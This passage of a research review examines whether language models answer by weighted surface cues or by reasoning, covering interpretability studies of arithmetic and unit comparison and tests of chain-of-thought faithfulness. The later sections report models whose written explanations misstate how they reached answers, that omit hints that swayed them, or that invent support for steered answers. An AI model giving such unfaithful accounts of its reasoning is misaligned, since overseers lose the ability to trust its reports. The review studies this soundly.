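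This supports describing the models' answers on credit applications as a weighted sum, but it provides little evidence about how they handle constraints. The models received a structured list of facts, none of which made the others irrelevant. A careful credit officer might also add up the evidence in such a case.

The weights also changed when Weller and Barkett described the bank's past weighting in the prompt. The models' average relative weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and their weight on the length of the loan rose from 0.06 to 0.18, but their weight on sex and marital status stayed at about half the bank's 0.16. For the court cases, a similar description raised GPT-5.4-nano's similarity by 0.906. Weller and Barkett treat the fitted weights as the function a model implements, but they acknowledge that a weighted sum leaves out interactions and any cue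 they did not code. Hoffman's more modest interpretation fits the evidence better.

### Whose report to believe

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested how 13 models weigh conflicting reports in 500 invented scenarios. In one test, two sources disagreed about a fact, such as which cabinet held a binder. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and changed nothing else, so a model that relied on the better record would change its answer.

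| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

These figures come from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Nearly all the models in the table could identify the better source when asked separately, but some made almost no use of that information. *Represented but misread* (2026) captures this distinction by splitting the judge's side of the lens into two lenses, one for how the model encodes the cues and one for how it turns that encoding into an answer. A surrogate fitted only to answers cannot show which of the two is at fault. Comparisons between models also need some caution, because Zhang and colleagues turned off thinking for the Qwen models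 but ran the commercial ones with their providers' settings.

A cue's influence also depended on the set-up. Tracing reports to separate pieces of evidence instead of a shared one changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.7 percentage points in one design and 42.3 in another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such effects do not reflect a single weight independent of context. That may be right, but a constant weight on the log-odds scale could also have produced both results, because percentages are a poor measure of weights. In the first design, the sources' records alone moved choices by 94.3 points, which left little room for anything else to change them.

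The effects of changing the prompt are stronger evidence that the cue weights vary. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Arranging the facts by source and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4 points. Adding even irrelevant text cut the influence of report order from 41.8 to 16.0 points.

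When a trusted record settled the disputed fact, 11 of the 13 models answered at least 96% of the questions correctly. The two smallest Qwen models failed, mostly because they did not reply in the required format. So in most models, a decisive fact overrode the other cues when the prompt stated it. Stating the constraint had similarly helped in the closer pairs by Li and colleagues.

### Whether the weights carry over

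Lehmann and colleagues fitted a new surrogate for every combination of model, attribute and wording, so the river study can't be used to tell whether the same weights apply across them. The surrogates could be highly accurate for both rivers and stadiums even if the weights for the two were quite different.

The evidence for stable weights is better within one kind of task. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote their scenarios in more natural language, the effect of swapping the records stayed similar for Grok 4.3 (73.0 and 78.8 points) and Claude Opus 4.7 (33.0 and 27.8). But the effect of independent evidence on Claude fell from 55.0 to 32.1 points. Weighted sums also predict answers to some new combinations of cues well. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) tested models that accept images and text on combinations not used for fitting.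 In three of the fits for larger models, a weighted sum explained 76% to 87% of the variation, and letting the cues interact changed that by at most 0.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues also found almost no gain from adding interactions for the five Qwen models with enough valid answers. This is weak evidence that the cues' effects simply add, because the sources' records hardly affected those models. Larger changes in context often change the weights, as happened here with the bank's policy and the rule for weighing evidence, and with the shoppers' remarks in the product study by Sun and colleagues.

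### A test for the fixed-curve claim

Researchers should test a surrogate on answers they did not use to fit it, and report its accuracy on the questions where the cues and the correct rule disagree. Suppose the two agree on 80 of 100 questions, and a model gives the shared answer on all 80. On the other 20, it follows the cues 12 times and the rule eight times. The surrogate then predicts 92% of the model's answers and the correct rule predicts 88%, but on the 20 questions where they disagree, the surrogate predicts only 60%.

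Minimal pairs make the comparison stricter. A surrogate that leaves out the edited fact must predict the same answer for both versions, so it gets one of them wrong whenever the model switches. If S is the model's selectivity, the share of answers each can predict is:

surrogate without the fact: at most 1 − S/2

correct rule: (1 + S)/2, the model's balanced accuracy

The correct rule is therefore certain to predict more answers than any surrogate without the deciding fact if the selectivity S is above 0.5. On the closer pairs by Li and colleagues, S is above 0.5 for nine of the ten models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a selectivity of 0.876, the correct rule predicts about 94% of the answers, and no such surrogate could predict more than about 56%. The exception is Llama 4 Scout, with a selectivity of 0.410. The rule predicts about 70% of its answers, while a surrogate without the fact might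 predict as many as 79%.

For most of these models, then, surface cues alone describe the answers less well than the correct rule does. Pairs with a weak cue cannot rule out a surrogate that also gives the constraint a fixed weight. Testing that surrogate requires stronger cues and new tasks, with the weights frozen. The study of image and text models includes a test of this kind, which compares weights carried over from one pair of cues with weights refitted to another. Researchers could do the same for everyday constraints by fitting the weights to car-wash questions and using them to predict answers about a different errand.

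## What interventions inside models show

A surrogate that stayed accurate on new tasks would still describe only a model's answers. A gate and a weighted sum can give the same answer to every question researchers ask, so researchers can't tell from the answers alone how a model arrives at them. Researchers can also record the numbers an open-weight model computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and let the computation continue. Such a change is called an *intervention*. If the answer changes too, the altered part had some influence on it.

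Arithmetic suits this work well because every problem has one right answer and the correct rule is simple.

### Finding the neurons that do arithmetic

A language model computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for each token of the text and updates it layer by layer. *Attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and *MLP blocks* transform the information at each token with thousands of simple units called *neurons*. The final state at the last token determines the probability of each possible next token.

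Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the parts of four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) that solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". They used *activation patching*. They first ran a model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored its internal activity. They then ran it on the original problem, but replaced the activity of one part with the stored version. The effect of the swap is

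E = ½ · { [P\*(r′) − P(r′)] / P(r′) + [P(r) − P\*(r)] / P\*(r) }

Here r is the original answer (158), r′ is the other problem's answer (38), and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the swap. E is large if the swap makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely.

Only a few attention heads mattered, and they copied the two numbers and the operator to the last token. MLP blocks in the middle and late layers then produced the answer there. When the researchers replaced the activity of every other component with its average, these heads and MLP blocks preserved 96% of the model's performance. The researchers also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from internal states. In Llama3-8B, probes could recover the answer accurately only at the last token and from layer 16 onward.

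Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct arithmetic. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division shared some of these neurons, but about 45% of each operation's important neurons mattered only for that operation.

### The bag of heuristics

To learn what a neuron responds to, the researchers plotted its activity for every pair of numbers. One neuron was active in subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the result left a certain remainder after division. An active neuron can raise the scores of answers that fit its pattern. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often pass information to later layers instead.

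In an invented example, each such rule adds one point to every answer that fits it. Together, the rules can pick out 158, although none of them identifies it alone.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Between 130 and 165 | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work independently and in no particular order. They tested it by silencing all the neurons of one type, such as those for even first numbers. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The model still solved many problems because other heuristics still favored the right answer.

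In a second experiment, the researchers silenced different neurons for each problem, choosing those whose patterns the problem fit. Accuracy fell much further than when they silenced the same number of neurons whose patterns it didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. This was true at every stage of training they examined, so the heuristics had not replaced some earlier method.

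The researchers also compared problems that Llama3-8B solved with those it failed to solve. On average, the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons, but together those neurons boosted the correct answer slightly less.

These experiments are good evidence that the neurons matter, but weaker evidence that the labels describe them fully. The researchers chose the categories by looking at the plots, and counted a neuron as a match if its strongest responses overlapped enough with a category. They classified 91% of the important neurons this way, but a neuron labeled "result between 150 and 180" could also respond to something the label leaves out.

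### Addition on a clock

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found more structure in similar models. GPT-J solved 80.5% of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Pythia-6.9B solved 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B solved 98.0%.

In these models, the internal state for a number a is close to a fixed linear combination of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

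The first quantity increases steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives the number's position on a circle, like the hand of a clock with T marks. On a clock with ten marks, 36 and 56 share a position because both end in 6, and a clock with two marks separates odd numbers from even ones. Combining a line with a circle gives a spiral, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalized *helix*.

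To add on a clock, one turns the hand twice. For 36 + 59, a turn of six marks and then nine marks on the ten-mark clock ends at 5, the last digit of 95. A model could compute this with the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

The clocks complement one another. The numbers 94 and 95 are easy to confuse on the 100-mark clock, where they are only 3.6 degrees apart, but they are 36 degrees apart on the ten-mark clock.

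Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J adds numbers by representing them as helices. They changed the first number in a sum, then tried to restore the original answer by patching in either the original internal state or a curve fitted to it. The original state raised the original answer's score by 8.34, a fitted helix raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. Further patching indicated that attention heads move the two numbers' helices to the last token, MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into an answer.

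The researchers could not isolate the step in which the model turns two helices into one, so it remains a hypothesis that the model uses the identity. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. The researchers acknowledge that the clock could be one method among several. On three of five other number tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix worked worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size.

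Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar division of labor in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum at about 92 while another worked out that the last digit was 5, which together point to 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, so its explanation was not a reliable guide to its computation. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts.

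### Two descriptions of the same neurons

These accounts agree that the model combines approximate information about the size of the answer with exact information about remainders. Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark also describe attention heads as carrying the numbers and a small share of MLP neurons as computing the answer.

The heuristic and clock accounts may describe the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons for addition rose and fell with the two numbers and their sum, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 or 100. A neuron that responds most strongly to every tenth sum fits the description of a remainder heuristic, but it can also be using the ten-mark clock. Formulas based on the helix reproduced the inputs well enough to preserve about 75% of the neurons' performance.

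Researchers still disagree about whether the pieces form one algorithm. Removing the helix from the internal state of a number hurt GPT-J's performance about as much as removing the whole state, so the heuristics for addition probably depend on a common representation. But Nikankin and colleagues found gaps that a clean algorithm would not have, such as neurons that respond to most, but not all, problems with an even first number. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) adds a third description, in which separate circuits handle different digit positions. It also reviews earlier work and concludes that a unified account is still missing.

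The agreement matters more than the dispute for the question of fixed response curves. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 depends on both numbers, so the effect of changing one number depends on the other. Whatever rules the individual neurons follow, Llama3.1-8B's answers to sums changed correctly with the numbers 98% of the time, so the model reasons on these sums in the working sense of the term.

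### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Comparing measurements is closer to the car-wash question, because an obvious cue can lead to the wrong answer. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (June 2026), Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues asked seven open-weight models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The number 110 is much bigger than 1.2, but a meter is 100 times as long as a centimeter, so 1.2 m is larger.

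Let r₁ and r₂ be the two numerals and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of their units in meters. The correct answer depends on the sign of

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

The first bracket is the numeral difference and the second is the unit difference. In base-10 logarithms, the numeral difference is 2.04 − 0.08 = 1.96 and the unit difference is −2 − 0 = −2. The margin is −0.04, so the second quantity is slightly larger.

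The models did worse when the two quantities were closer. In one test, accuracy was 100% when the larger quantity was at least ten times the smaller, but 75% to 79% when it was less than about 1.6 times the smaller. This drop alone doesn't suggest that the models used heuristics, because a model that converted the units correctly but with some noise would also make most of its mistakes on close comparisons.

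To find out what the language models were responding to, Sasaki and colleagues fitted surrogate models to the decision scores. Here, the score compares the log-probabilities of writing out each quantity, averaged over its tokens. The table shows how much of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's scores each surrogate explained on metric-length questions not used for fitting. Close questions have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

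| Surrogate's features | All questions | Close questions |
|---|---|---|
| Margin (the correct variable) | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact numeral and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Direction of each difference only | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Each difference in coarse steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |

On close questions, two coarse cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained about three quarters of the variation, while the margin explained almost nothing. Results were similar in other models and with other units.

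Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers selected the close questions. The margin barely varies among them, so it can hardly explain large differences in the score. The high figure for the coarse cues is more informative. Different metric units of length differ by a factor of at least ten, so if two lengths in different units are nearly equal, the one with the larger unit must have the smaller numeral. The coarse cues then indicate only which side has the larger unit. Since this predicts the score so well, the model must systematically favor one kind of quantity when the two are close.

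Some of this preference could be for the text of an answer rather than the quantity it stands for, because longer numerals make longer answers. But surrogates based on first digits or digit count explained at most 18.6% of the variation on close questions. Accuracy also dropped in the same way when the models answered "A" or "B".

The coarse cues can't fully explain correct answers. If the first length changes from 110 cm to 130 cm, the correct answer switches, but the larger numeral is still on the left and the larger unit is still on the right. A surrogate that uses only these directions therefore predicts the same score for both questions. Qwen3-4B-Base would have to use finer information to get both right. Its accuracy on close questions suggests that it sometimes does, although that figure includes same-unit pairs, which are easier.

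### Swapping parts of a comparison

Sasaki and colleagues next tried to change the answers by altering the internal state. They used a method that searches a model's internal state for a portion that behaves like a chosen variable. The search succeeds if replacing that portion with the same portion from another question changes the answer as changing the variable would.

For example, a model that reads "110 cm or 1.2 m" should choose the second length. The researchers replace the portion for the numeral difference with the one from "900 cm or 3 m", where the difference is 2.48, and the portion for the unit difference with the one from "4 cm or 7 m", where the difference is −2. The sum is now +0.48, so the model should choose the first length, although the text has not changed.

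In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, such swaps produced the predicted answer about 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When every method was tested on the same questions, swapping the numeral and unit differences worked 89% of the time, and swapping the two complete quantities worked 81% of the time. Swapping untrained portions of the same size worked at close to the chance rate.

The swaps show that the model's internal state contains separate, usable information about numerals and units. They are weaker evidence for heuristics, because the predicted answer always came from the sum of the exact numeral and unit differences, and that sum is the correct margin. The same margin can also be written as

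margin = (log r₁ + log s₁) − (log r₂ + log s₂)

In this version, the model puts each quantity on a common scale and then compares them. In the earlier one, it compares numerals and units separately and then adds the results. Both methods are exact. The swaps favor the earlier version as a description of how the parts are organized, but a model that followed it without error would pass the test perfectly, so the case for heuristics depends on the surrogates.

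Sasaki and colleagues write that heuristic and exact computation may coexist in the same model, and that their methods cannot rule out exact computation. They claim that coarse cues explain the models' behavior better than the alternatives they tested.

### Information that does not reach the answer

A model can also contain the right information but give an answer that doesn't depend on it. *Represented but misread*, from November 2026, examines this in six open-weight models before and after *post-training*, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. One task was to judge statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true.

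Probes separated the true negated statements from the false ones perfectly in every base model, but the models' own answers often did not. The base version of OLMo 2 7B favored "True" more strongly for a randomly chosen true statement than for a randomly chosen false one about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B, the figure was about 27%, so it tended to rank the statements backward. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B ranked them perfectly.

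A further probe suggests what went wrong. The researcher trained it on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it ranked false negated statements above true ones, as though it responded to whether the city is in the country but not to the word "not". In the terms used for the car wash, the match between city and country is a cue, and the negation should reverse its effect. The study did not test whether individual answers followed this cue.

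After *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, both models ranked at least 99% of such pairs correctly. To locate the change, the researcher patched internal states from the fine-tuned version into the base version, at the few tokens between the statement and the answer. Patching at layer 16 of 32 fully repaired the base version's answers in both models. So the base version's later layers could already produce the right answer when the right information was available at those tokens.

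In Apertus, most of the repair was at these later tokens from early on. In OLMo 2, it first appeared at the statement itself, where patching at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had therefore partly changed how OLMo 2 represented a negated statement, as well as how it used that representation. A probe can miss such a change because it shows only that information is present in some form.

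Post-training also made models worse at telling whether German texts came from a person or an AI in 14 of 18 comparisons. A typical probe ranked about 83% of pairs correctly for short chat messages and at least 97% for longer texts, but the models' answers were often close to chance or below it. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so the words in the texts were enough to tell them apart.

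To see whether training could change which cues a model uses, the researcher fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on about 2,000 correctly labeled news articles, mixed with ordinary dialogues. A control version used the same articles with random labels. The table shows approximate ranking accuracy on other texts.

| | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | 48% | 94% |
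| Textbook summaries | 51% | 84% |
| Short chat messages | 44% | 34% |

Training on news made the model worse at judging chat messages because some features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats. A probe trained on news in the base model, before fine-tuning, also ranked the chats backward. The fine-tuned model's answers to individual chats correlated with that probe's scores at 0.68, compared with 0.04 with random labels. The model had learned to rely on cues that it already represented and that work for news, so its rule is a heuristic in the ordinary sense.

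These results distinguish two possible causes of a car-wash failure. The model may not infer that the car must be there, or it may infer this but not use it. The closer pairs by Li and colleagues suggest the first cause, but probing for the unstated constraint would test this more directly.

### Why a heuristic need not be a fixed curve

A model can use heuristics without answering by a fixed curve. Suppose it adds up many simple rules, each with a fixed weight that counts only when the rule's pattern fits the question. If every pattern involves only one feature, the model matches the strongest version of the fixed-curve claim. For example, "the place is near" might add 3 points for walking and "the errand needs the car" might subtract 2, so the model would still recommend walking to a nearby car wash.

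Now suppose the first rule has a more specific pattern, "the place is near and the errand does not need the car". A nearby coffee shop still scores +3, but a car wash scores −2 at every distance. Whether the errand needs the car now determines whether distance affects the answer, although the model still only adds up simple rules with fixed weights. With enough rules of this kind, a model can reproduce the correct answers to any finite set of questions. The arithmetic neurons are a partial example, since many respond to combinations of two numbers.

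A fixed formula can also be exactly right. The correct rule for comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m is a weighted sum of four logarithms, with the same weights in every question. Fixed weights cause errors only when they are applied to the wrong features, or when the effect of one feature should depend on another.

Internal evidence could settle which of these descriptions fits the car-wash errors. Researchers would look for the neurons that push the answer toward "walk" when a place is near, then check whether their effect is as strong for a car wash as for a coffee shop. Equal effects would support the claim that nearness has a fixed weight. If the effect disappeared for the car wash, the model would be switching off the nearness cue at that point, and any remaining error would have to come from elsewhere.

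Studying a model's internal computation is easiest when the prompt is short and the answer is a single word. In 2025, Anthropic reported that it took people a few hours to understand the computation behind a prompt of tens of words, and that its methods would have to improve before they could handle the thousands of words in a long chain of thought.

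## What changes when a model reasons in writing first

Li and colleagues' response curves show a model's preference before it writes any reasoning. If writing out its reasoning affects the answer, a model whose immediate preference depends on distance could still give advice that accounts for where the car has to be.

### Two accounts of written reasoning

One explanation is that when a model reasons in writing, it writes down the missing constraint. That text becomes part of the model's input, so it should help about as much as stating the constraint in the prompt did on the closer pairs.

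Let q be the probability that the model's text states the constraint. Then

P(drive) = q · P(drive | constraint written) + (1 − q) · P(drive | constraint not written)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recommends driving 98% of the time when its written reasoning includes the constraint. Without the constraint, it recommends driving 10% of the time at 50 meters and 95% of the time at ten kilometers. Let q be the probability that the reasoning includes the constraint. If q is 0.1, the model recommends driving 19% of the time at 50 meters and 95% at ten kilometers. If q is 0.9, those rates are 89% and 98%, so distance has much less effect. In practice, q may also depend on distance, because a very short distance could lead the model to write about walking instead.

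According to the rival account, the model's answer is in effect fixed before it starts to write, and the text only justifies that answer. Researchers call this *post-hoc reasoning*. Some replies visibly take this form. Wu and colleagues reproduce one in which the model recommends walking and then lists its reasons, which come too late to affect the recommendation.

If the written reasoning determines the answer, the answer should be hard to predict from the model's internal state before the writing starts, and changing the deciding sentence should change the answer. If the answer is already fixed by then, researchers should be able to read it from the internal state, and editing the text should not change it. Pushing the internal state toward the other answer should then also make the model write new reasons for that answer.

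### Making a model state the task

In his first study, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question, with the distance set at 100 meters, 20 times under each of six conditions. Some conditions used STAR, an interview technique in which the model describes the situation, task, action and result in that order.

| Added to the question | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| Role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
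| Role and facts about the user and car | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

Making the model state what it had to achieve helped much more than supplying the facts, which included that the car was parked in the user's driveway. Giving the model the role made its replies longer but produced no successes, so extra text was not enough.

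In all 17 successes with the role and STAR, the task line was about getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it was about the person. Jo concludes that writing the goal down brings out the constraint. The rival account also fits this pattern, because a model already likely to recommend driving might write a task line about the car. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to set the task line by hand and check whether the answer changes with it.

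Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its thinking mode off. With the same short STAR prompt, the model succeeded in all 100 runs. When the STAR steps were part of a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching product, it succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which he thinks made the model answer before working through the steps. In a separate test, one reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through STAR, noted that the car had to be driven there, and ended by recommending driving. That reply is a poor guide to the typical failure, because in the condition with no successes, his scoring found no reply that mentioned the constraint. The long prompt also included instructions to answer in 30 to 60 words and to speak as a job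 candidate, and he did not test these separately.

He also didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so we can't tell how much STAR contributed to the perfect score. Both studies use one question and one family of models. Similar prompts had little effect on Li and colleagues' closer pairs.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict a model's answer from its internal state just before the chain of thought. They tested five small chat models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The table averages the results over the five models. The last column is the chance that the probe ranks a question the model will answer "yes" above one it will answer "no", so 0.5 is guessing.

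| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this social behavior acceptable? | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Does this contain an anachronism? | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Is this sports sentence plausible? | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

The answer was easiest to predict before the model began writing on the questions where reasoning helped least. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out the answer to the logic questions while writing. But some models don't fit this pattern. Gemma 2 2B's answers to the logic questions were the hardest to predict, yet reasoning did not help it at all, so they may have been hard to predict because it was partly guessing. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning, although its answers were the easiest to predict of the five models'.

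A probe can also succeed by picking up features of the question that predict the answer. The researchers therefore pushed the model's internal state along the probe's direction (*steering*). This reversed answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions, and the model often wrote made-up support for the new answer. In one case it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

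*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in two reasoning models deciding whether to use a software tool. A probe predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning with a score above 0.9, and this early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. When the models reasoned first, the strongest steering reversed 11% to 79% of decisions. For example, when asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not. Under steering, its reasoning concluded that it should set the volume to 100.

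These results show that a model can write a fluent case for an answer that researchers have forced on it. They are weaker evidence that the answer was fixed in advance, because both teams kept steering the model while it wrote. The steering could have changed the answer by changing the reasoning.

*Why2Speak* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a model that had to decide whether to intervene. With reasoning turned off, a probe of the model's internal state predicted the decision almost perfectly (0.997) before the model wrote anything. With reasoning on, the internal state before the reasoning revealed little more about the decision than the words of the prompt did, and the probe's score rose to 0.976 only after the reasoning.

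The difficulty of the question explains part of this disagreement. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at successive points in their reasoning. At each point they tried to identify the model's answer by using a probe, by forcing the model to answer at once, and by asking another model what answer the text had reached so far. On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the text revealed a conclusion. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started much lower and rose gradually as the reasoning continued. The contrast between the two tests was sharp for DeepSeek-R1 and milder for GPT-OSS-120B.

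Stopping the model when the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. So even on the hard questions, some of the writing came after the answer had settled. Remarks such as "wait" and sudden changes of approach appeared almost only in responses where the probe's reading also shifted a lot, which suggests they reflect real uncertainty.

### Deleting and editing the reasoning

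Even when a model's answer can be read early, the reasoning text may still influence it. Cox and colleagues tested this by replacing the chain of thought with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed. They then replaced it with reasoning containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, where the models hardly needed to reason, more than half the answers changed in every model. A model may therefore follow bad reasoning even on questions it can answer without any.

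Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and let the model continue. The new answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on grade-school math, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a harder set of reasoning tasks. The kind of edit does not explain the difference, since changing a number or an operator led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the grade-school problems but 64.5% of a harder set of arithmetic problems.

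Jia and Mu go too far in calling the reasoning on easy tasks decorative, because the model kept writing after the altered step and could have taken the correct number from the question again. Correcting a false step is also better reasoning than following it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason, was less likely to carry the error forward, which may mean that it checked its written work rather than ignored it. On the harder tasks, some wrong answers may have been new mistakes, and Jia and Mu acknowledge that it can be difficult to attribute a wrong answer to the altered step.

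Editing studies can also mistake copying for reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain mainly follows an explicit line such as "the answer is X", even if the earlier steps imply a different answer. Jia and Mu reduce this problem by cutting the chain short, although one of their edits inserts a confident statement of a wrong answer. But copying can't explain every result. According to *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models can reach the right final answer after corrupted reasoning even when researchers remove the question, so they must be recovering something useful from the text.

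### Influences that the text leaves out

Another test checks whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. Researchers record the model's answer to a question, then add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

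Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 74.8%. He suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model explain the increase. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Models may sometimes have switched answers for reasons unrelated to the hint, in which case they had no influence to report.

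An omission shows that the text is an incomplete account of what affected the answer. It does not show that the text had no effect. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated two routes by which a hint could raise the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = P(question with hint, original text) − P(original question, original text)

indirect effect = P(original question, text written after the hint) − P(original question, original text)

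Here P is the probability of the hinted answer given a question and a chain of thought. The indirect effect measures the hint's influence through the chain of thought, since the question no longer contains the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the researchers found an indirect effect in all three small models on all three tasks, even though the chain of thought never mentioned the hint. When the hint was an answer key in the question's metadata, the direct effect was usually larger.

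So a hint often changes the answer partly through the written reasoning. But the text may have this effect simply because it states the hinted answer, which the model then copies. The indirect effect shows that the text affects the answer, but it can't show that the steps in it matter.

### Why it helps to write down where things stand

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) offers a theory of how training a model to predict the next token can produce both pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning, which it treats as the ends of a spectrum. In this theory, a model learns to reason step by step when the next token depends only on a little recent text, and relies on pattern recognition when that token depends on a lot of text.

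If only the last c tokens determine what may come next, each worked solution is a path through a *de Bruijn graph*. This graph has a point for every possible run of c tokens and an arrow for each token that may follow. For example, if c is 4, adding a 1 to 0110 leads to 1101.

There are usually far fewer arrows than paths. Take an invented task with 20 steps and two possible tokens at each step, where only the previous token matters. It has 2²⁰ solutions, about a million, but only 19 × 4 = 76 arrows. Four well-chosen solutions contain every arrow. Nadgir and colleagues prove that if the examples are random, the average number needed to cover a share 1 − ε of the paths is at most

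number of arrows / ε

A path is covered if each of its arrows appears in at least one example. Covering 95% of the million solutions therefore takes at most 76 / 0.05 = 1,520 examples on average. A model that has learned the arrows can combine them into solutions it has never seen. In experiments with small models, the number of examples needed grew in proportion to the number of arrows.

If the next token depends on text much further back, most contexts are new, so the model has to rely on their overall resemblance to its training examples. This pattern recognition can use a lot of context, so it differs from a fixed curve over a few cues.

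A model can keep the relevant context short by writing down the current *state*, meaning everything from its earlier work that the next steps need. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to solve equations. It solved 97.3% of the test problems when it wrote out the new equation after every operation, but only 58.7% when it listed the operations without writing the new equations. That was hardly more than the 56.4% it solved with no reasoning.

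In a second task, models had to predict where characters in a story would look for an object. Models that wrote down who believed what after each event answered 86.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 43.8% for models that retold the story and described only the changes. The two kinds of text were roughly similar in length, so their content mattered more than their length. A few key sentences, with a median length of 38 tokens, were enough for models to answer 69.4% correctly.

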